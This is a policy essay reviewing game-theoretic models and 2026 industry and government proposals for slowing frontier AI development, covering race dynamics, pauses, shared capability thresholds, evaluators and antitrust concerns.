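Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing because the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically. In the example, if the second state got 25% of the value, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25 and the survival threshold from 37.5 to 50. At 40%, both would be 62.5, and the gap would disappear. Tan therefore suggests that the competitors agree in advance to share the winnings.

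Second place has been valuable in the commercial AI market so far, since several companies with similar models all have paying customers. The assumption that second place is worth little is more plausible for a system that could quickly disable a rival state's weapons or take over its research. But a state that expected to be dominated might doubt that the winner would keep a promise to share, so an agreement to share would be weakest when it was most needed.

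#### If holding back lowers the risk

The harm cancels out only if the rival will launch anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first may preserve the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research. But the model compares going first with coming second at the same moment, so a state that holds back gains no extra safety.

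A simple example shows what changes if both states can hold back. Each chooses once whether to launch. A state gains 30 if it launches alone and 15 if both launch. Any launch brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

| What the two states do | Harm of 100 | Harm of 200 | Harm of 200, and a second launch adds 10 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
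| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state launches alone | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Only the rival launches | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Both launch | −5 | −25 | −45 |

When the harm is 100, launching is better whatever the rival does, so both states launch and lose 5, although both could have had 0 by holding back. When the harm is 200, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects a launch, it should still launch, which leaves it 15 better off than holding back, just as when the harm is 100. Tan's cancellation is therefore correct when the rival is certain to launch, and only then. In the last column, a second launch adds enough risk that holding back is better whatever the rival does.

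With a harm of 200 and no added risk, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of a rival launch is below 40%. With a harm of 400, it should hold back if that chance is below about 77%. A warning shot that raised both states' estimates of the harm could therefore make restraint possible, contrary to Tan's claim.

Tan cites a similar result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research institute RAND, who found that restraint can be stable when the harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas states already in a race assume the other will speed up. Washington and Beijing may well think this way, but evidence could change that belief, so what each can find out about the other matters a great deal.

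### When firms can see each other slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily in the background. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The leader can lower this risk for both firms by pausing. In Tan's model, neither state can lower the risk for both.

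In the simplest version, the disaster has a constant hazard λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. There are three cases:

- **λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).** The firms race, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
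- **λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.** Racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **λ is above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. More danger makes restraint easier here, which is the opposite of Tan's result. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so restraint would be easier still if the firms also cared about harm to other people.

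Pacing shrinks the leader's lead, because its rival catches up while it waits. The leader will refuse to pace if capability is already so far ahead of safety that the wait would be too long. Firms that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to agree before capability gets that far ahead.

Firms also need to see each other's progress. If a firm's work stays hidden until it releases a model, it can break the agreement and build a lead before its rival responds. When racing and pacing are both possible, pacing may last only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company, such as METR's, could shorten that delay.

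Tan warns that better information could also cause a sprint at the end, if a state that is behind learns that its rival is about to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little support for this. Its results suggest that participants who fell behind in a short, simplified race made more unsafe choices, and that their opponents' behaviour mattered too. These findings came from exploratory analyses, so they are better treated as a hypothesis. If they are right, an agreement needs to give the side that is behind something to lose by breaking it.

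### Whether a compulsory wait could backfire

A government could remove some of the pressure by making every company wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that this could make AI systems worse. Qi models two firms that improve their systems until they announce that they have finished. A regulator then freezes each system for review before release. Suppose that without the rule both firms would release after 12 months, and that the review takes three. Qi concludes that they would finish at month nine and still release at month 12, with three fewer months of work in each system.

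Qi's equations don't support this conclusion. A wait that applies equally to both firms reduces all their payoffs in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best time to finish. Both would finish at month 12, as before, and release the same models at month 15.

The worry is reasonable if the firms are racing toward a fixed date. Suppose a foreign competitor, outside the regulator's reach, will release its model at month 12. A firm that wants to match that date but must wait three months before release has to finish by month nine. Compulsory waits are therefore more likely to lower quality when they don't apply to a serious competitor.

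Qi points out that the problem disappears even in the original model if developers may keep improving their systems during the review. A regulator could allow this, provided it tested the final version again. Qi prefers a minimum safety standard, which a developer can't meet by finishing early. But a fixed wait is much easier to enforce, because someone has to define and measure a standard, and Qi notes that European officials have struggled to write technical standards for the AI Act.

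### Promises that depend on other promises

Developers might also agree to be careful without a government requiring it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs for a large prize. In the main example, a developer can work safely, which costs more, or cut corners and go 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that cuts corners may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy the strategies that do best.

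When the chance of disaster is below a third, the whole group does best if developers cut corners. Above a third, the group does best if developers work safely, but they tend to cut corners anyway until the chance reaches about 78%. Punishing everyone who cuts corners can prevent this, but it also discourages risks worth taking when disaster is unlikely.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers promise each other to work safely. A developer that breaks its promise is punished by being slowed down. One that refuses to promise isn't punished, but it gains no head start over a developer that promises only if the other does, because that developer will then cut corners too. These promises reduced corner-cutting where it hurt the group and mostly didn't where it helped. When punishing set the punisher back as much as the offender, some developers made the promise and broke it. Qi similarly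 finds that firms ignore promises about release dates if nobody can detect and punish a breach.

In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is a poor fit for catastrophes. With an engineered pandemic, for example, a developer that refuses to promise precautions puts everyone at risk, and a competitor that responds by weakening its own precautions adds to the danger. A laboratory could make expensive commitments, such as delaying a launch, conditional on what its rivals do, and keep its basic protections regardless.

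### What one company can achieve alone

Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a binding rule would help by adding competition to the scenario used earlier to time a pause. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Each considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If the laboratories race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

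In this model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083. If all the laboratories follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because none of them falls behind. Most of the difference comes from the prize, since if being early didn't affect who won, sharing the danger among three laboratories would raise the required reduction only to 0.0075.

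If one laboratory alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow down only a little, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule, but it is enough to make Kaplan's statement too strong if the model is roughly right. However, the laboratory would lose most of its chance of winning, and the model doesn't include what it could have done for safety as a leader.

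These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, and the benefit of safety research is the same guess as in the pause model. A delay of more than four years would also need China's cooperation. If the rule can delay development by at most 12 months and safety research keeps its usual share of compute, the risk falls only to 47%.

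Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord could improve safety work, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so a company that waits can still lose its place to one that doesn't.

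### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in an essay for coordinated limits because laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". The essay did not give a numerical trigger for a pause, say how long it would last or explain how to enforce it, as Mink reported in the newsletter The Rundown.

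Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei later summarised the plan in three steps. Companies would give embedded outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

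The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping an agreement, and Anthropic has begun working with some of them. Such checks make waiting safer for a competitor that can rely on the findings. But none of the three steps specifies a test result that would start a slowdown, so the evaluators had little to enforce at that stage.

#### Amodei's waiting period

In the second essay, published in November, Amodei proposed laws with a clearer trigger. When a company developed a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices, and the government or organisations it licensed would test the models.

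A law like this would restore some of the value of waiting, because every American company would lose the same time. In the earlier audit, testing and deciding took two months and building the safeguards took four, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover the testing and deciding but little of the building. The trigger is also vague, so a company could argue that each new model was only slightly better than the last, unless the agency measured improvement from a fixed starting point.

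Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. Using its model, the group estimates that applying the waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

Lifland's larger objection concerns China. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads his essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause followed by talks with China, thinks that making the risks very small would take far longer than the American lead. One purpose of the pause would be to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

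Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In terms of the two-state example, he appears to think China would probably go ahead whatever the United States did, while Lifland thinks a pause might make China less likely to go ahead. Neither has strong evidence. Lifland's plan allows for the possibility that he is wrong, but a failed attempt would use up some of the lead. An agreement would also depend on verification methods, most of which still need years of research.

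#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that developers need "shared standards, including regarding when development should slow or stop". OpenAI wants Congress to make safety requirements compulsory for the few companies with the most capable models, and offered to start a voluntary version with other laboratories in the meantime.

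On November 30 the company went further and proposed a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of its post. At each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grew.

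OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a limit. Developers can calculate perplexity early, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own scores over time. But later training can give a model dangerous skills without improving its perplexity much, so the other tests would have to detect those skills. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

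OpenAI has said more about who should check. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, along with independent assessors and similar institutions in other countries that recognise each other's evidence. These bodies would need the power to stop a developer, or at least to tell its competitors that it had exceeded a limit.

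A shared limit could restore the value of waiting better than a fixed delay, because it would last until the safeguards worked. A laboratory that reached it would know its rivals had to stop there too. The leading laboratory would lose most, since the others could catch up while it waited. If the rules were vague about the evidence needed to go beyond the limit, the leader would have a strong reason to settle for weak evidence.

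OpenAI also reported that it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, even though this somewhat weakened its competitive position. The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes accept such a setback. But OpenAI had made no promise that rivals could rely on, so the pause gave them little reason to slow down too. Pausing tests also delays what the company learns about its models, so it makes sense mainly if the tests themselves are risky or the staff are needed elsewhere.

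### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

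The subscribers' concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to delay better products may be protecting their profits, and customers can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason. But Gan and Qi both find that adding competitors tends to make a race faster and more dangerous, so the usual assumption that more competition is better may not hold here. Gan thinks the law could treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. According to Gan, US guidance already calls for weighing the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of banning them outright.

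Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can weaken a joint commitment. Lawyers may advise companies not to discuss what would make them pause, leaving each company to guess what the others will do. In the two-state example with a harm of 200, raising the estimated chance that a rival launches from 30% to 50% is enough to make a state launch too.

If a legislature sets the limit, companies can obey it without making an agreement with one another. The law can also punish companies that break the limit, which would be hard to do under a voluntary agreement. Until such a law exists, each company could publish its own trigger and let outside evaluators report whether the company has kept to it. Rivals could then see that the company was waiting without having to negotiate with it.
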